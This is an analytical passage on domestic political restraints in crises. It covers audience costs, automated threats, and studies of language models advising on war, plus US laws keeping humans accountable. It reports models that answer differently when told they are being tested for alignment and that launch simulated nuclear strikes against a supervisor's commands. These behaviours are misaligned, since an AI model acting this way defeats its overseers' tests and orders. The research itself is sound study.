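Historians and political scientists have mostly found little evidence of audience costs in real crises. Snyder and Borghard reviewed crises since 1945, including Suez, the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Sino-Indian War and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any evidence that audience costs had affected them. Marc Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis*, examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that democracies prevailed because their opponents understood that a democratic leader could not back down without serious political damage at home.

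Snyder and Borghard think leaders seldom make the kind of threat that audience cost theory requires. Leaders warn of "grave consequences" without specifying what or when, because they are finding out how much risk the other side will take and want to keep their options open. If they later retreat, they can say the opponent's action was not the one they had warned against, or that a small concession has settled the matter. An earlier study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no twentieth-century crisis in which a threat committed a leader who was not already committed.

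They also argue that voters care much more about the policy itself than about whether it matches what the leader said. They found no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Obama's policy on Syria in 2013 seems to fit this pattern. He had warned the year before that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line", and critics called him weak when no strikes followed, but polls found that more Americans opposed strikes than supported them.

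A hawkish public may punish a retreat whether or not anyone made a threat, because people care about their country's honour. Senator Kennedy's appeal to American credibility in the debate over Iran, for example, did not depend on a broken promise. Authoritarian opponents may also not understand that democratic publics punish leaders who back down from threats. If a foreign ruler thinks democratic politicians say whatever suits them, a public threat will not impress him, however severe that punishment would be.

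Defenders of the theory reply that if audience costs work, leaders will avoid bluffs they might have to abandon, so historians will find few who were punished for backing down. This explains why such cases are rare, but it answers Trachtenberg less convincingly. If fear of the audience had shaped a crisis, the leaders or their opponents should have mentioned it in private, even if nobody backed down. Gartzke and Lupu share the critics' doubts about audience costs and accept that case studies can be a good way to detect causes, but this particular evidence did not convince them.

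The experiments and the history may be easier to reconcile than either side suggests. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites an experiment by Michal Smetana and colleagues in which Americans punished leaders for abandoning explicit nuclear threats but not ambiguous ones. A leader who knows this has a reason to be vague. Audience costs would then be real but rare, and would matter mainly when a leader has made a clear threat that the public wants carried out. They are a weaker constraint for delegation to remove than a required parliamentary vote before a war.

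### Threats that a machine would carry out

Audience costs make a threat believable because leaders who back down suffer politically at home, and automation could do the same by making it impossible to back down. Thomas Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that other ways of committing oneself, such as delegating the launch to a junior officer, still depend on a person who might refuse. A computer would carry out the threat however disastrous the result, unless somebody had programmed it to take that into account.

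An experiment in Britain used a fictional scenario set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia. Participants first read that Vladimir Putin had publicly warned NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. This warning did not mention nuclear weapons. Participants then read one of two versions of a stronger threat, in which Putin explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO makes such an attack. In one version Putin keeps the final decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically once Russian sensors detect a NATO attack.

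The first study surveyed 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. Automation added to the effect. People who read about the automated system put the chance of a nuclear launch 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and 20 percent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group.

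This version explicitly said that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a harder test on about 1,060 more members of the public, then used the weaker wording with 117 members of parliament. All three studies gave some evidence that automation makes a threat more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent. Members of the public thought the automated system was more likely to cause an accidental launch, while the members of parliament did not.

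The experiments provide evidence that a machine can make a threat more believable to its targets. That it can replace audience costs is an inference. Putin made his threat publicly in every version, so any audience costs of backing down were always present, and the experiments measured what automation added to them. They did not test an automated threat made in secret by a leader with no domestic audience.

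If the inference is right, delegation removes an advantage that Fearon thought belonged to accountable leaders. A dictator whom nobody can punish could gain credibility by delegating escalation decisions to an AI system. A democratic leader could also make a believable threat without putting it before voters, who would lose the chance to object to the commitment.

The machine works as a substitute only if the other side believes it is switched on. In the experiments, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that it was. A neighbour across the strait would usually have no such confirmation and could not inspect the code, so it would have to consider whether the prime minister was bluffing about the machine. This brings back the problem the machine was supposed to solve. An override that lets ministers stop a mistaken strike also makes the threat less credible, because an opponent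 who knows about the override can hope they will use it.

Greater credibility does not guarantee fewer wars either. Suppose human leaders threaten retaliation in 100 crises. Opponents defy the threat in 20 of them, and the leaders retaliate in half of those, so there are 10 wars. If the threats are automated, opponents defy them in only 10 crises, but the system retaliates every time, so there are still 10 wars. If the system also mistakes something harmless for an attack in 3 of the other 90 crises, there are 13 wars. An automated threat therefore has to deter far more attacks than a human one just to offset the loss of the leader's ability to relent.

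A human leader who has made a public threat can still decide to accept the political damage of backing down rather than fight. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) illustrates the difference with the Soviet Perimeter system. Once such a system was triggered, there would be little chance to override it or calm the crisis. Leaders may see this danger themselves, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* raises the possibility that the risks of AI will make decision-makers more careful about where they use it. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results are not an argument for building automated launch systems, but are a reason to expect that some states will be tempted to build them.

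### Blaming the machine for an attack

After the system in the strait has struck the battery, the prime minister might tell voters that the software acted on its own. This excuse would be an attempt to avoid the punishment for belligerence that Kertzer and Brutger separated out, rather than an audience cost in the strict sense, since nobody has backed down. Their experiment concerned human leaders, so it cannot show how much the excuse would reduce that punishment.

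The best evidence is indirect. When the members of parliament Tomz studied explained why a dictator might suffer more for backing down, some said that a leader who rules alone must take all the blame, while a democratic leader can pass some of it to others. Politicians evidently think that spreading the blame protects them. If they delegated to an AI system, they could also blame the system, the company that built it, and the officer who switched it on.

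To use this excuse, the prime minister has to admit that the government let software start a fight, and someone will ask who approved that. Jungherr and colleagues' survey found British opposition to lethal autonomy, so the admission could do more political damage than the strike itself. But the prime minister will only need the excuse if the strike goes badly. If it destroys the battery and the neighbour backs off, the government can take credit for buying the system. A leader who can take credit for successes and sometimes shift the blame for failures has a higher political bias in Jackson and Morelli's sense.

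Foreign governments would judge the excuse too. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, suspected that national security professionals see an algorithm's judgments and actions differently from a person's, and that this could affect decisions about using force. In two survey experiments on American national security experts, they found that the use of AI by both friendly and rival forces affected the experts' decisions.

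This is direct evidence that a machine's involvement can change how professionals respond in a crisis. It suggests that the neighbour's generals might react differently to a strike launched by software than to one the prime minister had ordered. It is much weaker evidence about voters, because recommending a response to another country's action is a different task from deciding whether to re-elect a government that has blamed its computers.

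### Citing the machine for a retreat

Machine advice could be more useful to a leader who wants to back down. Suppose that on day 8 of the public confrontation, an AI system finds evidence that the battery's crew fired on the frigate by mistake. The prime minister can announce that new information has changed the situation, the kind of justification that reduced punishment in the experiments. If it halves the penalty for retreating on day 11, from 55 to 27.5, that penalty is smaller than the loss from war, which is still 30. The prime minister therefore retreats, and the war in the table does not happen.

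No experiment described here tested whether voters accept new information from a machine as readily as from a person. Voters might trust a machine's information less, although in Shereshevsky's experiment on approving strikes, more detailed information closed that gap. A prime minister who could explain what the system had found and show the evidence would probably do better with voters than one who said only that the computer advised against war.

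An excuse that always lets leaders back down would also weaken their threats, because opponents would expect them to use it. In the earlier example, only a quarter of the prime ministers who would not fight were willing to bluff. If a convenient assessment made retreat so easy that three-quarters of them bluffed, the threat would raise the neighbour's estimate of the chance that the prime minister would fight from 30 percent to only 36. The neighbour would expect to lose about 15 by resisting, less than the 20 it would lose by removing the battery, so it would keep the battery.

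The effect on audience costs also depends on what the AI system recommends. If it had advised a strike and the prime minister backed down, the opposition could cite the advice as proof of weakness, and backing down would do more political damage than if nobody had consulted the system.

### When there is no time for a threat

When the system fires at 2:11, one minute after the missile hits the frigate, the prime minister has not threatened anyone, so there is no promise to break and *t* in Fearon's inequality is practically zero. By definition, then, audience costs neither restrain nor encourage the first strike. The same is true of a strike that the prime minister orders by telephone.

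The loss of time also limits what each side can learn. In Fearon's model, the neighbour learns how determined the prime minister is by watching the government hold out for days while retreat becomes more politically damaging. If the system strikes within a minute, the neighbour learns only that the system's conditions were met. It still does not know whether the ministers would fight a war over the strait, and they know no more about the neighbour. If private information is a main cause of war, as Fearon argues, a fast exchange leaves that cause in place, and the soldiers' deaths add to the dispute.

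The crisis will probably slow down by morning, and the government can then start making public threats. Tomz found that audience costs rise with escalation, which suggests that these threats would be harder to abandon than threats made before any shooting. If the strike alone has raised the penalty for retreat to 20, and the penalty grows by another 5 a day, it passes the cost of war after two days instead of six. The penalty would start lower if voters did not hold the machine's strike against a leader who later retreats. They might not, but no experiment has tested this.

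A government can restore audience costs by announcing its preset rule in advance. If the cabinet declares that its navy will automatically strike any battery that hits a ship, it has made a public threat, and its neighbours, the opposition and the press may have months to respond. But voters can then punish the government for breaking its promise. A minister who suspects that the system is about to strike the wrong target would have to consider how it would look to switch it off just when it seemed to be needed. If the cabinet keeps the rule secret, nobody can accuse the minister of backing down, but the rule cannot deter the neighbours either.

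## Do AI advisors take domestic politics into account?

A human leader who has no time to consult voters can still imagine their reaction, and an AI system might do something similar. If it recommended fewer strikes when the public opposed a war, its advice could preserve some of the restraint that voters provide.

This question matters most for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because militaries have begun to use them for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several American projects, including Thunderforge, which the Pentagon wants to draft operations plans and test them in automated wargames. Researchers can study a language model by asking it to play a national leader and changing one fact at a time to see how its answers change.

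### An experiment on starting wars

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, on five scenarios resembling wars of this century, including an invasion to topple a regime suspected of rebuilding weapons of mass destruction and a landing on a self-governing island. Each scenario ended by asking whether to order an invasion within a month, and the model answered with a score from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely).

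Each scenario also contained seven forecasts, each with two possible values. This gave 128 combinations per scenario, or 640 versions across the five scenarios. Chupilkin ran each version 100 times because the model does not always give the same answer. Every combination appeared equally often, so the effect of a forecast is the difference between the average scores under its two values.

| Forecast | First value | Second value | Change in the average score |
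|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | 25% | 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of a quick victory | 30% or less | 70% or more | +22.9 |
| Window of opportunity | Stable for a year | Closing soon | +1.1 |
| Civilian deaths in the invaded country | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
| Economic damage | 2% of GDP or less | 5% of GDP or more | −6.5 |
| Deaths among the invading troops | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
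| International condemnation | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |

The four costs together lowered the score by about 29 points, only slightly more than strong domestic support raised it. The sizes of these effects partly depend on the values Chupilkin picked. For example, support rose by 40 percentage points, while civilian deaths might only double. The table therefore does not show that public opinion would outweigh civilian lives in every case.

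Domestic support also changed how much the other forecasts mattered. Chupilkin's results imply an average score of about 15 when support was weak and victory unlikely, 30 when only victory was likely, 32 when only support was strong, and 63 when both were favourable. A likely victory was not enough to bring the average above 50 without public support. High military deaths lowered the score by about 10 points in popular wars but only 5 in unpopular ones. Chupilkin contrasts this with the common view that leaders worry less about losses when the public is behind them. Unpopular wars probably scored so low already that high deaths could not lower the score much further.

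Public opinion could push GPT-4o-mini towards a popular war, just as it could push the Israeli politicians in Tomz and colleagues' experiment.

### How much the model matters

Chupilkin repeated one scenario, the invasion of a neighbour moving towards a rival alliance, with four other models. Strong domestic support raised the score for invading, out of 100, by 19 points for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 13 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 6 for Claude Haiku 3.0 and 1 for GPT-4o. Chupilkin calls the results "remarkably consistent" because support was among the main influences in nearly every model, but the difference between 19 points and 1 is large for a government choosing an adviser. GPT-4o's average score was about 2, so it hardly favoured invasion even with public support. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, a likely victory lowered the score by almost 8 points, which is hard to explain as strategic reasoning.

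*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, September 2026) reports an experiment on 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The experiment varied five forecasts, each described only as "low" or "high". A high chance of success had the largest effect, raising scores by 1.14 standard deviations, a unit based on how much each model's scores typically vary. High civilian casualties lowered scores by 0.81 standard deviations, and strong domestic support raised them by 0.60.

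Domestic support thus fell from first place to third, while civilian deaths rose from the least important cost to the most important. Newer models may give civilians more weight, but the two experiments also used different wording, and "high" may suggest far more deaths than 10,000. Comparing the experiments can't show how much of the change came from the models and how much from the wording.

In the new experiment, beginning the prompt with "You are tested for alignment with human values" also lowered the models' average willingness to start a war from about 21 to 7 and halved the effect of domestic support to 0.30 standard deviations. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive. But a defence ministry that told a system it was being tested might conclude that the system hardly ever favours war and is little influenced by public opinion. In a real crisis, without that sentence,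 the same system could be more willing to recommend a popular war.

### Why a support figure cannot replace the public

In both experiments, the researcher supplied the level of domestic support as a line of text. In the strait at 2:14, nobody has polled voters about the shore battery, so the figure would have to come from an old poll, an aide's guess or another system's forecast. Suppose 25 percent of voters would support a war with a good chance of victory, but an official who wants the war enters 65 percent. With GPT-4o-mini, that would raise the average score from about 30 to 63. Actual support would still be 25 percent, and the government would find this out afterwards.

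Human leaders also act on beliefs about voters, and aides can mislead them with a poll as easily as they can mislead software. It may therefore seem unfair to hold software to a higher standard.

A prime minister who misjudges voters can lose office, which is a reason to ask where a public opinion figure came from. An AI system doesn't face that risk, and its response to the figure depends on training and instructions that the government or its supplier can change. They could tell the system to disregard public opinion, or leave the figure out, but they can't control voters this way.

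Voters and legislators can also act without waiting for the government to consult them. A member of parliament can ask why a frigate entered a strait, a newspaper can discover that a battery fired by mistake, and reservists can fail to report for duty. A system that receives only a figure for public support won't have this information unless someone adds it to the input.

Opposition weighed as one factor among several is also a weaker constraint than a veto. When the Turkish government fell three votes short in 2003, better odds of victory could not make up for the missing votes. In Chupilkin's experiments, good military prospects could partly offset public opposition. Neither experiment included a parliamentary vote, a coalition partner's refusal or a shortage of soldiers, so they do not show how the models would treat those constraints.

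AI systems may violate even a direct prohibition in their instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations with 12 models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. An officer can also disobey an order, but other crew members or a locked weapon can still prevent the launch, a safeguard that is missing when the prohibition exists only in a prompt.

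The effect of an AI system's attention to public opinion depends on what the government has delegated. If the system only advises, that attention adds to the constraint voters already place on leaders. A prime minister who has just woken up may benefit from a reminder that most voters oppose a war. If the system acts on its own judgment, only the public-opinion figure in its instructions represents the public before the missiles are launched.

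### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have had language models act out whole crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had several copies of a model run rival countries in a simulated world. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, though peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their answers.

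In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) held a tournament between three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Over 21 games and 329 turns, they played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both sides moved at once, and any nuclear-level action, including a threat, had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one.

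Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets, were used in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

The list of actions included eight kinds of concession, from symbolic gestures to surrender, but no model ever chose one. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did in about 7 percent of choices. When the models de-escalated, they used less violence but offered the opponent nothing.

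GPT-5.2 escalated far more when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 percent of games. If this pattern holds outside the game, a system that seemed cautious in ordinary testing could recommend escalation in the crises where ministers have the least time to question it.

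Time pressure may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, the models were told that the opponent might launch a nuclear attack within hours and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the tournament cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadlines mattered.

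### Leaders without voters

The leaders in Payne's tournament had almost no domestic politics to consider. One was an elected president who worried about looking weak, and the other had staked his reputation on challenging the established powers. The prompts included no parliament, opposition party, opinion polls or reluctant conscripts for either leader. In one scenario the leader faced opponents at home, but the prompt described them as helping the enemy with a planned coup.

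Foreign audiences, by contrast, appeared repeatedly in the prompts, with warnings that allies would defect, rivals would become bolder and the world would see weakness if the models backed down. These warnings work like audience costs imposed from abroad. In the prompts, only the enemy would punish a leader for using nuclear weapons.

The tournament is therefore good evidence of what these models can do when they are not told about any domestic restraints, but it doesn't show that they would ignore a hostile public. Chupilkin's results suggest that adding a hostile public might have changed some of the models' choices, but Payne did not test this.

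### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A much larger test found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and the company Scale AI gave eight models 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. About half the scenarios concerned escalation. In those, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which state the model advised and asked every question five times, with the options in random order.

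Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the share of answers that chose either a threat or actual use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. The share also varied with the state receiving the advice, averaging 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy, so the researchers do not call it bias.

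The models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This would make it easy for an official to keep asking until a system gave the advice they wanted. Suppose a system recommends striking the shore battery in one run out of five, on average. An official who wants that answer and asks five times has about a 67 percent chance of getting it at least once, and could then show the prime minister only that answer.

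The benchmark provides little evidence about domestic constraints because it did not vary public support or legislative consent. Its questions on arms control and on acquiring nuclear weapons always included a local official's opinion, so the researchers could not measure that opinion's effect.

More encouragingly, a quarter of the answers given on China's behalf in a follow-up check mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Models can apparently bring up a state's commitments when advising it. A system might likewise remind a prime minister that the constitution requires a vote, but the benchmark did not test this. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) says its researchers do not think AI should make nuclear decisions at all.

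### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the games explains much of the escalation. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They placed two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border crisis and let AI players set their own aims and write their own moves. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When they then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

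League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Also, unlike in Payne's game, their players wrote their own moves and started without a set goal, and League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered. A fixed list of moves could matter if it leaves out those a model would otherwise suggest. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in 19 percent of answers on escalation and 14 of 24 answers on arms control. In all 14, the model proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original list did not allow.

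Payne's rules also rewarded escalation. The side that escalated more on a given turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In an earlier study by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models given three geopolitical scenarios in English chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions. The language of diplomacy seemed to make them more cautious.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a game in which launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory without retaliation. The model was told that its leaders expected it to win, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Working in English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs when its side was losing badly, but never when the sides were level or its own side was far ahead. In one test, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese instead of English cut its launch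 rate from 93 to 37 percent.

But the game does not fully explain escalation, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run of Touchent's game, even though its side was already winning and had no need to launch, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In one of Payne's games, however, two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. The rate of escalation therefore depends on both the model and the task, so a high rate in one game does not reliably predict how often the same model would escalate elsewhere.

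If goals matter as much as League and Dawson suspect, the wording of a military system's instructions becomes a political decision. A cabinet that tells its system only to protect the fleet from further attack has left out the autumn election, the reservists and parliament. The system may pursue that goal well and still recommend a strike that the ministers would have rejected after weighing everything they care about.

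### What simulations can show about real governments

A simulation can show that a model is capable of a particular mistake, but it is much harder to show that a model is safe. If a system makes no such mistake in 100 test games, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, even if the games were exactly like real crises. Partly for this reason, Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that open-ended wargames are useful for stress-testing AI systems that influence decisions, but cannot by themselves justify using those systems in planning or crisis response.

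Real crises also differ from the games. A military would give a model its own instructions, documents and tools, which could change its answers. The models may also be partly repeating history. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else was happening in the game. A model that relies on Cold War examples in a game about the Cold War might behave differently in a new kind of crisis.

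None of these studies tested how a real government would act on the advice. In the strait crisis, an admiral might dismiss the recommendation, or the foreign minister might persuade the prime minister to wait. A model that recommends a strike in a tenth of its runs will therefore not necessarily cause a strike in a tenth of crises. The studies are more informative about systems that can launch a strike without an official's approval.

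A government's choice of AI supplier can also change how much harm it is likely to cause. In 90 simulated conflicts, Drinkall found that Meta's LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of about 3.5 civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.9 for Google's Gemini 2.5. Those models are old, and the simulations tested targeting during a conflict, not the decision to start one. Still, voters who object to civilian deaths would have reason to care which model their government buys, though they are unlikely to hear about the choice.

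There is less evidence about the models of late 2026. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on their own side, when the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the other side's civilians were Iranian and in none of 32 when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. A blogger's informal test of one short story is weak evidence of how a model would behave in general. If the pattern held in the strait, the advice to the prime minister would partly reflect a preference about the neighbour's nationality that neither the cabinet nor the voters had chosen.

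The most direct way to test whether a domestic constraint can still influence advice from an AI system would be to vary the constraint. Researchers could tell a system that parliament had refused consent, or give it a figure for public support that contradicted recent polls, and see whether it changed its recommendation or questioned the figure. None of the experiments and wargames described here did either.

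## Laws that would keep accountable people in charge

Governments cannot rely on AI systems to weigh domestic constraints on their own, so some lawmakers want to reserve certain decisions for people. But keeping a person in the process does not protect every constraint. If a duty officer in the strait approves the strike at 2:11, voters know whom to blame, but the cabinet still meets too late and parliament learns about the strike from the news.

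### Rules in force

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that these weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Senior officials must review most new systems before development and again before use, but nobody has to approve each shot. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that "appropriate levels" has never been clearly defined.

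The directive keeps a commander accountable for what a weapon does, so it mainly protects the restraint that comes from fear of blame. It binds the Pentagon but not the president, and a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote. Congress requires the secretary to report any changes, and the Pentagon must also report regularly on the autonomous weapons it approves. The fiscal 2026 defence act has a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons, which LawAI lists as notable. Congress might therefore notice if the Pentagon openly granted an exception, but probably not if an officer approved targets without looking at them. The directive also exempts cyber operations, where Deeks expected states to adopt autonomy early.

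Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This policy guides the executive branch but is weaker than a ban. It sets no penalty and creates no special inspection, so a breach might come to light only through a whistleblower or an accident.

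In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is a political commitment, and neither country agreed to let the other inspect its command systems. Officials in either country could still cite the statement internally to argue against automating a launch.

These nuclear commitments protect only one of the four conditions, the presence of an accountable person. They do not protect legislative consent, since an American president can already order a nuclear launch without asking Congress. They also allow a machine to do Petrov's job of judging whether an attack is real.

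### The Senate committee's text for fiscal 2027

Congress sets much of U.S. defence policy in an annual National Defense Authorization Act. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Section 1647 would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law, so a defence secretary could no longer change those parts without Congress. The section would also make it official policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

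The bill would require commanders and operators to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It defines this as the ability to understand the system's situation, supervise it, intervene, and ensure that it obeys the law. The bill also sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but these only describe how dangerous a failure would be, and neither specifies how long a person must have to consider a target.

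That omission matters when targets are attacked as quickly as in the war with Iran. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a Pentagon official's sworn declaration that AI had contributed to the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes. Many officers were presumably working at once, so each may have had longer. But an investigator who found that an officer had spent ten seconds on a target would have no fixed standard for deciding whether that was enough.

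The bill also requires ways to intervene in or stop the use of force at every stage of a mission. In the strait, this might let ministers halt a second strike even if they were too late for the first. But the requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a missile that nobody can recall and then argue that a means of recall was not appropriate given its design.

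To help investigators find breaches, the Pentagon would have to keep records of a system's target data, its decision logic and its operators' actions. In the strait, these records might show whether the duty officer studied the evidence for a minute or approved the strike in two seconds. A central repository, modelled on aviation safety reporting, would collect failures and near misses, including cases in which a system selected a target its commander had not intended, even if nobody fired. Operators could report concerns about a weapon without fear of reprisal.

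Most of this information would stay inside the Pentagon. Congress would get an annual report on how the section was working, but the Pentagon would not have to tell Congress about every incident. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration's budget request would also cut funding by two-thirds for the Pentagon's testing office, which would check whether the systems work in realistic conditions.

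The clearest rule in the section bans using AI for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike section 1638, this is a prohibition. It does not cover AI that chooses targets for nuclear weapons, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. Another clause limits the whole section to lethal autonomous weapons and AI that supports lethal targeting, so government lawyers might have to decide whether the section covers a program that advises a president to launch but does not select a target.

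Under a closing provision, nothing in the section prevents the rapid deployment of military AI in a crisis or war. A defence secretary could cite this provision to deploy a system before the reviews were complete, when time to object was already short.

As far as the public record shows, these rules were still proposals in early December 2026. The House passed its version of the act by 216 votes to 212, as Williams reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House's text with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists no compromise text. If Congress does not finish the bill before the next Congress meets on 3 January, it will lapse and the new Congress will have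 to start again.

### The decision that most rules leave out

If the Senate's text were law and the frigate in the strait were American, an officer would have to exercise judgment over the strike on the battery. But section 1647 would not require the president or Congress to consider whether that strike might start a war.

The Senate committee's text defines the "decision to engage" as an official's choice to authorize force against a validated target. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), from which the committee borrowed, similarly defines "use of force" as force applied to a target. Under these definitions, an officer can properly approve a hundred targets without anyone deciding whether the country should be fighting.

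| Rule | Nuclear launch | Attacks on individual targets | Starting or widening a conventional war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No specific rule | Requires human judgment | No rule |
| Section 1638 | Statement of policy | No rule | No rule |
| Biden–Xi statement | Political commitment | No rule | No rule |
| Section 1647 of the Senate text | Ban on AI decisions | Requires human judgment, means of intervention and records | No rule |

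Other Senate bills have the same gap. Senator Slotkin's office argues in its summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". The bill bans AI from launching nuclear weapons, conducting mass surveillance of Americans, and killing without appropriate human judgment. It does not ban an AI system from deciding to start a conventional war, although such a war could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

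Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive the rule on autonomous killing in extraordinary circumstances, provided that the weapon made no more errors than trained human operators. The Senate committee's text has no such waiver. Error rates can be compared for some tasks. Just Security reports that Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time in early tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Nobody could calculate an error rate for decisions to go to war, because there are too few of them and people disagree about which were mistakes.

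The House's version comes closer to covering the decision to use force. It would make the Pentagon write or revise rules for AI that may "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, this includes systems for operational planning, so the rules could cover the three strike plans on the prime minister's screen as well as the missile. But the Pentagon would write the rules itself, and they would not bind a president deciding whether to go to war.

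A law can also name a person to blame. The HALO Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Congress, would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or "class of engagements". This would make it harder to blame the machine, but it could still protect the leader. If the public blames a navy captain for a strike that the president's policy made almost inevitable, the president has less to fear from another strike. A "class of engagements" could also be as broad as the preset rule on shore batteries, so a single approval in the spring might cover the strike that hits the barracks.

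International talks have done little to fill the gap. Most negotiations on autonomous weapons concern whether a machine may select and attack a target, which is about how states fight rather than whether they go to war. The United Nations has also begun discussing military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) was a briefing for informal exchanges in Geneva that June. Such exchanges could take up AI advice on going to war, but they are not binding.

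The UN Charter already restricts when states may use force, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. A state that acts in self-defence must immediately report this to the Security Council. The government would therefore have to explain to other states why the strike in the strait counted as self-defence. But the Charter doesn't require it to disclose that a machine fired, or to get its own parliament's approval.

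### Limits on permission given in advance

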